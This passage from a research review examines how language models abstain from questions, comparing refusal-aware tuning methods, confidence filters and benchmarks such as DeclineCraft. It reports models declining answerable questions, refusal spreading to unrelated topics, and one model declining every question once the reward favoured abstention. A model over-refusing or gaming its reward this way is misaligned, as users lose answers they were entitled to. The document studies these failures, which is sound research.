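People treated the most doubtful phrases almost exactly like refusals. If a model introduces a correct answer with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", most readers will discard it, which does nearly as much harm as a false abstention. The phrases in the middle had similar effects despite their different wording. "I believe" might suit an answer with a 55% chance of being right and "I'm fairly certain" one with an 85% chance, but readers relied on both equally often. Most of the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little.

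Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite a large experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which people were less likely to over-rely on a model's answers when it expressed doubt in the first person. Percentages are less ambiguous than words, and Band and colleagues note that many of their model's confidence statements were percentages. They leave open whether people and models interpret vaguer phrases the same way.

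Vague wording can also carry information that a plain range leaves out. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), a study in the theory of meaning, argues that "around" lets a speaker convey which values they think are more likely. "Around 1884" suggests that 1884 is the most likely year and that nearby years are more likely than distant ones, whereas "between 1880 and 1889" doesn't favor any year. For the engineer in the opening example, "around 1884" would tell the reader more than "in the 1880s", but a grader that checks only the decade would score them the same.

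## Does tuning teach a model where its knowledge ends, or only to decline more often?

The first two views assume that a model can learn to recognise the questions it would get wrong. If it can, better labels or rewards could reduce false abstentions without increasing errors. But training might only make the model more likely to decline any question. More correct abstentions would then mean fewer correct answers, and a new training method could only change how often the model declines. A confidence threshold outside the model already does that without retraining.

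Two rates together can distinguish these possibilities: the attempt rate on answerable questions (100% minus the false-abstention rate) and the correct-abstention rate (the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines). The table shows correct-abstention rates for a hypothetical model that declines whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, assuming that confidence has bell-shaped distributions of equal width for answerable and unanswerable questions. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two kinds of question.

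| Separation | Correct abstention at a 95% attempt rate | Correct abstention at an 80% attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.75 | 24% | 54% |
| AUROC 0.85 | 43% | 73% |

A model that goes from 24% to 54% along the top row has only raised its threshold, and its attempt rate falls by 15 percentage points. The rise from 24% to 43% down the first column happens because the model tells the questions apart better, so its attempt rate doesn't fall.

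Studies that publish a refusal rate for only answerable or only unanswerable questions can't show whether a model learned where its knowledge ends or just declines more often. On SelfAware, which has 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions, *Abstain-R1* reports only how often models refuse the unanswerable ones.

Combined scores can also mislead. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, moving along the top row raises the F1 score for abstention from 0.38 to 0.62 and lowers precision from 83% to 73%, although the model has learned nothing about what it knows. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports a similar pattern among several ways of fitting the fine-tuning data to a model's knowledge. One method, Recall Rewrite, had the best F1 on all three refusal tests but also the lowest precision, which more frequent refusals alone could explain.

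### How DeclineCraft measures both rates

*DeclineCraft* measures the two rates separately, using questions about the video game Minecraft. Developers keep adding to the game, so questions about recent additions can have answers that neither a model nor its documents contain. The researchers built a searchable corpus from 2,642 pages of the Minecraft Wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025. They based the unanswerable questions on 170 pages created after that date.

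A language model wrote each question about one fact from a chosen page and opened it with a short scenario about a player. A second model checked that the older pages contained answers to all of the answerable questions and none of the unanswerable ones. The researchers also reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand. The final set has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. A search of the older pages finds leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, which may lead a model to guess.

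A third model sorts the responses into abstentions, premise denials and attempted answers. Only an admission of missing knowledge counts as a correct abstention. A reply that copper horse armor does not exist is a premise denial, because the model cannot know what the developers have added since it was trained. A premise denial in response to an answerable question counts as an attempt. On a sample of 70 responses to unanswerable questions, the sorting matched the majority view of three human annotators 96% of the time. Three models, one of which also checked the questions, grade the answers and give half credit for partly correct ones.

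To check whether models had already learned the newer facts, the researchers also asked them the unanswerable questions without any documents. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its training data predate all the newer pages. The researchers conclude that such scores come from guesses based on older game rules.

A question counts as "answerable" here if the older pages contain the answer, even if the tested model can't produce it. The search returned the source passage for 91% of answerable questions, so some abstentions on the other 9% may have been sensible. The share of answerable questions a model declines therefore only approximates its false-abstention rate.

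### Attempt rates of released models

The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. Given five passages from a single search, the models attempted an average of 97% of the answerable questions (range 79% to 99.9%) and correctly declined an average of 56% of the unanswerable ones (range 13% to 88%). On this test, therefore, most released models err by answering too often.

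Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had the lowest attempt rate on answerable questions, 78.7%, and the highest correct-abstention rate, 87.7%. It declined to say which mob frightens cave spiders, although the first passage it received named armadillos. With reasoning turned on, its attempt rate rose to 96.0%, but its correct-abstention rate fell to 73.7%.

The attempt rate and the correct-abstention rate don't always trade off, because better information can improve both. In 33 of the 40 configurations, both were higher with retrieved passages than without documents. Without documents, the attempt rate averaged 91% and the correct-abstention rate only 17%.

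### Trust-Align and Abstain-R1

The researchers then tested three Qwen2.5 models that had been tuned to abstain. Trust-Align 3B and 7B learned through preference optimization to answer only from retrieved documents, and Abstain-R1 learned to explain what information is missing.

In the table, Abstain-R1's accuracy on attempted questions and the two untuned models' attempt rates are calculated from other published figures. The last column is a rough estimate based on the two rates and the same bell-curve assumption as before.

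| Model | Attempted, of answerable | Declined, of unanswerable | Accuracy on attempted questions | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untuned | about 98% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 0.87 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 89.3% | 52.2% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | about 96% | 57.0% | 60.5% | 0.91 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 42.7% | 89.7% | 57.4% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untuned, with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.9% | 75.7% | not reported | 0.84 |
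| Abstain-R1 3B | 73.1% | 87.7% | about 61% | 0.90 |

Both Trust-Align models declined more than half of the answerable questions, and their accuracy on the questions they still attempted barely changed. If they had been declining the questions they were likely to get wrong, accuracy should have risen clearly.

The questions that the tuned models declined were only a little harder for the untuned models than the full set. The untuned 3B model scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined and 49.1% on all 700. For the 7B pair, the figures were 52.4% and 57.9%. The declined questions accounted for about half of the untuned models' credit for correct answers, compared with about 57% if the same number had been declined at random.

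The researchers caution that these models were trained for other settings. Trust-Align learned to decline whenever the documents don't contain the answer, whereas this benchmark also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1 was trained without documents. The mismatch probably explains only part of why Trust-Align declines so often, since the search usually returned the right passage.

The result for Abstain-R1 is more favourable to tuning. Its prompt template alone raised the untuned model's correct-abstention rate from 35.7% to 75.7% and lowered its attempt rate by about 22 points. With the same prompt, tuning raised correct abstention by another 12 points and lowered the attempt rate by less than 3. Comparing the tuned model with an untuned model that lacked the prompt would have credited tuning with both gains. Because the attempt rates with the prompt were close, the further gain suggests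 that tuning did make the model better at telling the questions apart. But part of that gain may come from a change of wording. If tuning replaced "that item doesn't exist" with "I don't know", the correct-abstention rate would rise even if the model was no better at recognising what it didn't know.

The researchers conclude that tuning moved all three models along the trade-off frontier rather than beyond it. The frontier is the highest correct-abstention rate that any of the other 40 configurations reached at or above a given attempt rate. This comparison is demanding for a three-billion-parameter model because the frontier includes much larger models, such as Gemma 4 31B. The untuned 3B model started well below the frontier, which was 73.7% correct abstention at the model's attempt rate of about 98%.

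A tuned model can improve on its own starting point even if it only reaches the frontier and doesn't pass it. The frontier also can't rise any further below an attempt rate of 78.7%, because no other configuration was that cautious. To find out whether tuning did more than move a threshold, researchers would need to compare each tuned model with its own untuned version at several levels of caution.

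### A trained policy against a confidence filter

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, come closer to that comparison. They used Qwen3-14B and closed-book questions, and scored each response by a confidence threshold τ stated in the prompt. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds τ.

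They compared two ways of deciding when to answer:

- **A trained policy.** Reinforcement learning taught the model to answer or reply "IDK". The researchers trained four versions, which differed in how they compared responses and whether the reward followed the stated threshold.
- **A filter on the untuned model.** The model always answered, then judged whether its answer was true. The researchers converted that judgement to a probability using 500 TriviaQA questions, and the filter hid answers whose probability did not exceed τ.

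They also trained a separate selector for the filter, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights. It learned from 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was correct.

The researchers trained the policies at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and ran the main tests at 0.65 and 0.85. The results below are averages over the two test thresholds and, for trained systems, over three training runs. The policy shown is the version with the highest average score. The researchers did not refit anything for NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions.

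| System | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: wrong, of answers given | NQ-Open: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best trained policy | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter, untuned model's judgement | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
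| Filter, trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the trained policy appears to beat the plain filter on average coverage and errors, but it has a lower score. The averages don't show how much less the policy responded to the threshold than the filter did. When τ rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the policy's coverage fell by only 2 points, while the filter's fell from 40.2% to 0.1%. At 0.85, the policy was still giving answers that weren't reliable enough to earn points.

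Moon found similar problems when training OLMo 3 7B to follow stated thresholds. The model did not consistently follow thresholds it had not been trained on. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test Moon had specified in advance.

A smaller test with 200 TriviaQA questions compares the policy and the filter at similar coverage. At a threshold of 0.75, the policy answered 30% of the questions and got 27.5% of those answers wrong. The filter had a lower error rate at both higher coverage (23% wrong at 41% coverage) and lower coverage (17% wrong at 23.5% coverage). The policy seems no better at choosing which questions to answer than the untuned model's own judgement, although differences this size are uncertain with so few questions.

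The selector gives clearer evidence that training can improve the separation of correct answers from wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.65, both filters showed about 40% of TriviaQA answers, but the selector reduced the share that were wrong from 23.0% to 16.2%. It raised AUROC for this separation from 0.78 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.65 to 0.79 on NQ-Open. Rescaling the untuned model's judgement with the same training labels brought no gain, so the selector had learned to use information that this judgement missed. But the selector's score on NQ-Open was still negative, while a system that never answered would score zero.

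Terven and colleagues leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning can teach abstention. None of their three planned comparisons between policies gave a clear result, and the differences changed direction between training runs. Each policy trained on only 504 questions. The reward also sometimes carried no information about the threshold, τ. If all the sampled responses to a question are answers, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount, and the method removes that change when it subtracts the average reward of the other responses.

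Their exact-match grading was also too strict. A reviewer checked 150 responses and judged 40 of those marked wrong to be correct. Correcting these grades hardly changed the selector's advantage over the plain filter on TriviaQA.

### Answering better or choosing better

A tuned model can also make fewer errors because it knows more answers. Zhang and colleagues separate this from better abstention with an exact formula. Let *r₀* be the untuned model's error rate when it answers everything and *c* the tuned model's coverage. The error rate among the answers it gives is then

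*r₀*/*c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*)/*c*.

*A* is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions attempted. *D* is the share of declined questions that the untuned model answered incorrectly.

For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, *r₀* is about 0.40. TruthRL, the reinforcement learning method with fixed rewards, brought coverage to 0.727, with *A* = 0.061 and *D* = 0.862. The formula gives an error rate of 16.2%. A semantic-entropy filter on the untuned model, set to the same coverage, has an error rate of 22.1%. The filter leaves the answers unchanged, so its *A* is 0, and its *D* is 0.868, slightly higher than TruthRL's. TruthRL's lower error rate therefore comes entirely from answering better.

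Averaged over three models and three question sets, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the untuned model had got wrong. At the same coverage, the figure was 84.6% for semantic entropy, 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for average token probability. So TruthRL chose which questions to decline as well as the best of these filters, but no better. It needed only one response, though, while semantic entropy needs ten extra samples. Tuning can be useful even if it only makes the model act on information that previously took extra sampling to extract.

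Two other tuning methods did worse. The next table shows the average share of wrong answers. Each filter is set to the same coverage as the tuned model in its row. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the incentive to abstain during training.

| Tuned model | Tuned model: wrong | Untuned model with semantic entropy: wrong | Accuracy-trained model with a probe: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
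| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO made more errors than their original models would have with a filter. Supervised tuning itself may have introduced some of R-Tuning's extra errors.

Moon made a similar comparison with 12 released versions of small open models, none of which had specialised abstention training. The models' own abstentions discarded about 7 more correct answers per 100 than declining the same number of questions with the lowest P(True). But they discarded about 6 fewer than declining the questions each model predicted, before answering, that it was least likely to know. The second difference could be due to chance, and Moon warns that the results of such comparisons depend on the grader.

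### Tuned models that improve both rates

In several results from earlier sections, tuning improved both rates, or nearly did. On TriviaQA, three of the four models tuned by Yang and colleagues beat the prompted model on both. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, DPO gave more correct answers and more correct abstentions than prompting did. Most of CRaFT's reduction in errors, by contrast, came with a loss of correct answers.

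Tuning can teach a model something about where its knowledge ends even when it also makes the model decline more questions it should have answered. On Natural Questions, Yang and colleagues' model trained to state its confidence as a number declined 12.2% of the questions it should have answered, up from 5.0% with prompting. Its correct abstention rate rose from 19.8% to 47.3%. Under the bell-curve assumption, only raising the confidence threshold for answering would have increased that rate to about 36% for the same rise in false abstentions.

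The largest improvement comes from the original tests of Abstain-R1, where tuning made the model decline about seven times as many unanswerable questions but only slightly more answerable ones. No change in the threshold for declining could produce that result. But those unanswerable questions were defective, and their wording shows what is missing. A question about an unfamiliar engineer's birth year looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that tuning can teach a model to notice faulty questions, but much weaker evidence that the model can learn the limits of its memory this way.

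When answering from memory, tuned models often beat prompted ones on both rates, but in Zhang and colleagues' matched comparison, none was better at choosing when to answer than a good confidence filter on the untuned model. The most likely explanation is that the untuned model already has much of the information about which answers are unreliable. Prompting uses this information poorly, and tuning can teach the model to use it better. If so, better labels and rewards can still reduce false abstentions, but how far may depend on how much of this information the model already has.

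Changing the prompt alone usually does little to improve a model's choice of which questions to decline. Pan and colleagues tested five models and found that, between the most and least cautious prompts, the refusal rate changed on average by 98% of its mean. The Refusal Index, which measures how well refusals track errors, changed by only 7% on average, though the change in individual models ranged from a 19% fall to a 42% rise.

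### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies includes every comparison needed. *DeclineCraft* compares tuned models with prompted ones, but it has no confidence filter and doesn't match the two groups' attempt rates. Zhang and colleagues match coverage and use strong filters, but they don't test the untuned model with a prompt that lets it decline. Terven and colleagues test a prompt, a filter and a trained policy, but they trained the policy on few questions and didn't compare the three at the same coverage.

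A decisive experiment would start with one base model and produce four systems from it:

1. the untuned model with prompts of varying caution;
2. the untuned model with a confidence filter;
3. a model trained only for accuracy, with the same kind of filter;
4. models tuned to abstain, with several settings of the labels or reward.

The prompts should vary in form as well as in how much caution they encourage. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that simply adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions led models to choose it often. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word had a similar effect. A tuned model tested with such an option should therefore be compared with an untuned model given the same option.

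Researchers would then run a forced-answer test on every system, with several attempts at each question. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) already sorts test questions by whether the untuned model answered them correctly, and scores the tuned model separately on each group. Testing the tuned model in the same way would also show which questions it can no longer answer correctly.

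The test would compare the models' correct-abstention rates at the same attempt rate. If the tuned models only matched the prompted and filtered versions of the base model, tuning would have only moved the threshold for declining. If they beat both but did no better than the accuracy-trained model with a filter, the benefit would come from learning to answer. Only an advantage over all three would show that abstention training had taught the model more about where its knowledge ends.

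Matching the rates is hard because an added filter can only make a tuned model more cautious. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a TruthRL-trained Qwen3-8B, the model sometimes did better than the accuracy-trained model at low coverage on two of three question sets, but worse near TruthRL's original coverage. The experiment would therefore need tuned models that start with high attempt rates.

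It would also need more unanswerable questions than the 300 in *DeclineCraft*. With 300 questions, a correct-abstention rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, as large as many of the differences in dispute. Using 1,500 would reduce the margin to about 2.5 points. The study would still need several training runs per method, because the ranking of Terven and colleagues' policies changed from one run to the next.

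## Does trained abstention carry over correctly to other tasks and domains?

Researchers usually train abstention on a few thousand questions from one or two datasets, but people ask models about many other subjects. If training teaches a model to recognize when it lacks an answer, the model should decline the right questions on new subjects too. But it may learn something narrower, such as which topics it tends to get wrong, what kind of question usually has no answer, or which prompt wording usually goes with "I don't know". It would then decline too many questions on new subjects, or too few.

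The two rates in the previous section help distinguish these outcomes. If abstention transfers correctly, the model declines more of the new questions it can't answer and hardly any more of those it can. If it spreads, the false-abstention rate rises too. If it doesn't transfer at all, the model answers new questions as it did before the training.

### R-Tuning on new subjects

*R-Tuning* makes the best-known claim that trained abstention transfers correctly, calling refusal a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues trained three early models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on half of the domains in ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. They tested them on the other half. They did the same with the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

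In the main version of R-Tuning, the model always answers and then states whether it is sure. Zhang and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when correct answers come before wrong ones. On new domains, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. The largest gain was 13 points, for the 13-billion-parameter model on ParaRel, but the 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points on the same dataset.

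The researchers also trained the models on five datasets together and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval, where R-Tuning led by 1 to 5 points in average precision. This was an easy test of transfer because HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, one of the five training sets. Average precision also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, and it doesn't measure how many questions the model would decline.

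Another version of R-Tuning gives better evidence about false abstention, because it replaces the answers to unknown questions with phrases such as "It is not known". Zhang and colleagues report how many questions this version attempted and how accurate the original model was on them. These figures are enough to calculate how often the tuned model declined questions that the original model had answered correctly ("answerable" in the table) or wrongly ("other").

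| Test set | Model size | Trained domains: answerable declined | Trained domains: other declined | New domains: answerable declined | New domains: other declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 3B | 12% | 80% | 37% | 69% |
| ParaRel | 7B | 16% | 80% | 49% | 84% |
| ParaRel | 13B | 17% | 84% | 40% | 86% |
| MMLU | 13B | 43% | 68% | 37% | 65% |

On new domains in ParaRel, the false-abstention rate at least doubled, while correct abstention rose slightly for two models and fell for the smallest. Under the same bell-curve assumption as in the previous section, the AUROC fell from about 0.91 to between 0.72 and 0.83, meaning the models still separated the two kinds of question, but much less well.

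A likely reason is that ParaRel's domains seem to be types of fact. A model can do well on familiar domains by learning that it usually gets citizenship right and birthplaces wrong, which doesn't help with a type of fact it never saw in training. On MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter model did about as well on new subjects as on familiar ones, though not very well on either. The table leaves out the smaller models' MMLU results because those models were close to guessing, so most of their "answerable" questions were probably ones they had guessed correctly.

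Zhang and colleagues also tested unanswerable questions, such as the lifespan of an invented animal. The main version declined 87% to 99% of them, and the replacement version declined at least 98%. But the test included no answerable questions in the same style, and the replacement version had also declined many answerable ParaRel questions.

In their survey, Wen and colleagues contrast the R-Tuning claim with a study in which this kind of supervised tuning did not carry over well to other domains and models. Xu and colleagues report that supervised tuning for honesty often generalized poorly in their experiments.

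### From questions about time to other tests

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, tested a larger change of task. They trained Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, whose questions ask what was true at a particular time, such as who was married to an actress in 1966. Each question comes with a document, and the model should reply "No Answer" if the document doesn't contain the answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, HellaSwag and SQuAD, which have nothing to do with time. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and in SQuAD, it answers questions about a passage that may not contain the answer.

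HellaSwag and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, so the researchers made 12% of the questions unanswerable by deleting the correct option. They report true positives (unanswerable questions that the model declined) and false positives (answerable questions that it declined). The table shows these counts converted to percentages of the unanswerable and answerable questions, respectively, for models trained on the easier half of TimeQA.

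| Version | HellaSwag: unanswerable declined | HellaSwag: answerable declined | MMLU: unanswerable declined | MMLU: answerable declined | SQuAD: unanswerable declined | SQuAD: answerable declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untuned | 15.0 | 15.2 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 82.7 | 71.3 |
| 1.5B, supervised tuning | 17.9 | 9.1 | 11.7 | 7.6 | 68.7 | 45.3 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 2.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
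| 7B, untuned | 2.9 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 7B, supervised tuning | 13.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 | 5.2 | 69.4 | 22.5 |

Supervised tuning had its largest effect on the 7B model's SQuAD results. True positives rose from 193 to 1,062, but false positives also rose, from 19 to 330. The estimated AUROC rose only from about 0.78 to 0.81, so the model had mostly become more likely to decline.

SQuAD resembles TimeQA in that the model must judge whether a passage contains an answer. On the two multiple-choice sets, the tuned 7B model still answered more than 80% of the unanswerable questions. The 1.5B model declined far too many SQuAD questions before training, and supervised tuning made it decline fewer questions, both answerable and unanswerable.

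Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention outside TimeQA. On TimeQA, the trained model declined 38% of unanswerable questions and 9% of answerable ones. On SQuAD, it declined 15 of 3,000 questions, while the untuned model had declined more than 2,300. According to one passage, for example, pharmacists in the Netherlands often use a symbol called the Bowl of Hygieia. When asked which country no longer uses it, the trained model answered "Netherlands" instead of declining.

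Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to transfer to new domains. But their results are more about whether models abstain when the correct answer is missing from the options than about whether they abstain when they don't know it. The study counts a false positive whenever a 1.5B model declines an MMLU question that includes the correct option, even though the model may not know the answer.

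### When the prompt no longer mentions abstention

A model can also stop abstaining when only the instructions change. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on a dataset in which only half of the prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

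They conclude that the model's ability to decline depended on the instruction, and they advise developers to include one in the system prompt. Another possibility is that, during training, the model never said "I don't know" to the half of the prompts that lacked the instruction. If they used reinforcement learning here, as in their main experiments, training could reinforce only responses that the model produced, so there would have been no such responses to reinforce on those prompts.

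In the main experiments, abstention transferred better between sets of short factual questions. Wang and colleagues trained two models partly on TriviaQA and tested them on SimpleQA, which is much harder. For MiMo-7B, wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 12.4% of all questions, while correct answers stayed at 1.9%. For Qwen3-4B, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%.

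Most of the extra abstentions were sensible under the reward, which gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. On average, answering scored higher than declining only when the model had more than a 10% chance of being right. Before training, both models were right on fewer than 4% of the SimpleQA questions they attempted, compared with 12% to 13% afterwards.

The researchers also say that caution learned on short questions spread to long answers. When asked for short biographies, the trained Qwen model declined about 30% of the requests and the MiMo model about 20%. But the models had also trained on long answers, with a reward for responses in which every factual claim was correct. A refusal contains no claims, so it may have earned that reward too, and the models may have learned to decline long answers from that training instead. The researchers don't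 report how many of the declined biographies the models could have written accurately.

### Spread between neighbouring topics

In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) measured how far a learned refusal spreads from one topic to others. They trained models to decline questions about a harmless topic, such as rivers, whether or not the models knew the answers. Their benchmark, SELECT, arranges 394 topics and examples in a hierarchy. A model trained to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

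For each topic, supervised tuning used 320 refusals and 1,600 ordinary answers to questions about other topics. Across four models, tuning had the following effects:

| Questions about | Share declined |
|---|---|
| The chosen topic | 82% to 90% |
| Narrower topics within it | 76% to 85% |
| Neighbouring and broader topics | 22% to 41% |

The tuned models declined many related questions even though most of the training examples were ordinary answers. The program that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 9% of ordinary responses in a hand-checked sample, which may explain some of these apparent refusals but probably not most. The problem was worse for combined topics, such as books about people, where the models declined about half of the related questions they should have answered.

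Preference optimization after supervised tuning reduced this spread, and the models declined between 10% and 25% of neighbouring and broader questions. But they also declined only 49% to 74% of questions about the chosen topic, so part of the improvement came from declining fewer questions overall.

Vasisht and colleagues' models had good reason to learn the topic, because it determined which questions to decline, regardless of what the models knew. In refusal-aware tuning, the label is supposed to depend on what the model knows, but that often varies by topic too. If a model fails most of its training questions about minor painters, it may learn to decline questions about painters, including famous ones. The ParaRel results are consistent with this.

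### Questions with retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents before answering, so a model trained to abstain when it can't answer from memory may have to choose between answering and abstaining with search results in its prompt. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* applies R-Tuning to Qwen2.5-7B without documents, then tests the model with and without them. A different mismatch between training and testing may partly explain why the Trust-Align models declined so many questions in *DeclineCraft*.

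The study compares R-Tuning with training that puts documents in the prompt. One version was trained only with irrelevant documents and learned to say "I don't know" when it lacked the answer. A mixed version was also trained on examples with a useful document, where the target was the correct answer. In the table, "answerable" means the untuned model could usually answer without documents. The percentages come from published rates, which imply 300 test questions, 152 of them answerable.

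| Training | No documents: answerable declined | No documents: other declined | Ten irrelevant documents: answerable declined | Ten irrelevant documents: other declined | One useful document, nine irrelevant: all declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0% | 5% | 36% | 37% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 11% | 28% | 68% | 76% | 7% |
| Irrelevant documents only | 4% | 17% | 27% | 58% | 23% |
| Mixed documents | 0% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 0% |

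When given ten irrelevant documents, the untuned model declined questions it could answer almost as often as questions it couldn't. R-Tuning nearly doubled both rates. The training had taught the model something about which questions it could answer from memory, but with irrelevant documents it mainly made the model decline more often.

The version trained on irrelevant documents had fewer false abstentions when given such documents, but it still declined 23% of questions when one document contained the answer. The researchers suggest that it relied on its own knowledge and ignored the useful document. The mixed version avoided both problems but declined few of the questions it couldn't answer.

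Another version was trained on both kinds of document but no refusals. It never abstained, and it answered 43% of questions correctly when given ten irrelevant documents, compared with about 11% for the untuned model. Consistent with the third view, learning to answer well despite bad documents prevented more lost answers than learning to decline.

The researchers also propose a remedy that needs no further training. It compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents, and lets the model answer from memory when the documents seem unhelpful. On prompts with ten irrelevant documents, this lowered the false-abstention rate of the version trained on irrelevant documents from 46% under a simple confidence threshold to 18%. The researchers chose the thresholds on separate development data.

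In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the labels instead. They labeled a question as unknown only if neither the model's memory nor the retrieved documents contained the answer. They then trained the model with preference optimization, supervised tuning and a small extra task of predicting where the answer can be found.

They applied the method to three Llama models that other researchers had already trained to use search results. The tuned models declined 57% to 68% of the questions that neither source could answer. The published figures imply that the models also declined 12% to 21% of the answerable ones.

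Sun and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with simpler labels:

| What counts as known | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in memory or documents | 64% | 21% | 65% |
| Answer in documents | 49% | 33% | 77% |
| Answer in memory | 33% | 38% | 71% |

The "answerable: declined" figures are calculated from other published results. When the labels depended only on what the model remembered, it declined nearly twice as many answerable questions, with only a small increase in correct abstentions. It learned to decline questions it could have answered from the documents. These labels may also have increased the number of "I don't know" targets, which could account for part of the effect. Even so, a label that is right for closed-book questions can be wrong when the model has documents.

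### Mathematics, code and general requests

Few studies measure how closed-book abstention training affects unrelated tasks, and its effect on programming is largely unmeasured. For general requests such as summaries and advice, Yang and colleagues found almost no loss of helpfulness. Besides the GPT-4 ratings described earlier, a second automatic grader gave their untuned model 5.56 out of 10 and a tuned one 5.54. A few unnecessary refusals could still occur without changing these averages much.

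The results in mathematics are more concerning. In the TruthRL experiments, the R-Tuning model declined to answer most school mathematics problems, though plain fine-tuning alone had already made the model much worse at solving them.

Wang and colleagues tested their models on AIME, a mathematics competition. MiMo's accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 49% to 67%. Qwen3's fell from 63% to 55% in one version of the training and didn't change in another. They attribute Qwen3's losses to forgetting caused by lower-quality training data. They had also trained both models on mathematics problems, a quarter of them unanswerable, so the results don't isolate the effect of training on factual questions. The results also don't separate false abstentions from new errors.

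The tuning method also affects what a model loses. According to Wen and colleagues' survey, one study found that adjusting all of a model's weights made it refuse too much and forget general abilities, while LoRA reduced both problems. Training order can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trains models to decline both unknown questions and harmful requests. Training on unknown questions first preserved general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order substantially reduced both.

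### Question style, training data or prompt?

Question style seems to explain some of the failures. Abstention learned on TimeQA carried over mainly to SQuAD, the test most like it. Liang and colleagues report that Abstain-R1, which learned to explain what was missing from a question, abstained more often and better across most domains of their own test, but still rarely declined to answer multiple-choice MMLU questions. A list of options may prompt a model to choose one even if it has learned to decline, so low abstention on multiple-choice tests is weak evidence of how often it would abstain on open-ended questions.

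The mix of training data can affect a model's threshold for abstaining. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), the language model stays unchanged, and a small trained component determines whether it answers or abstains. Training that component on two datasets instead of one, with 2,000 examples either way, reduced the share of answerable questions it declined from 27% to 10% on HellaSwag, which was in neither training set. Adjusting the threshold afterwards brought no further improvement, so the researchers conclude that the more varied data had corrected a threshold set badly by training on a single dataset.

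The proportion of unanswerable questions matters as well as their variety. In the original TimeQA training data, 12% of questions had no answer. When Zhou and colleagues raised this to 50% before reinforcement learning, the model declined all 2,866 test questions, 2,544 of which had answers. Their reward gave 1 point for a correct abstention, so declining everything earned an average of 0.5 points on the balanced data, compared with 0.12 on the original. A model that still answered poorly could easily score well this way. More varied examples may therefore help where just adding more unanswerable ones does harm.

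The prompt is the best explanation when abstention disappears completely, as it did for Wang and colleagues, because they removed the instruction without changing the task. It explains the ParaRel results less well, since the form of the questions stayed the same there and only the domains changed.

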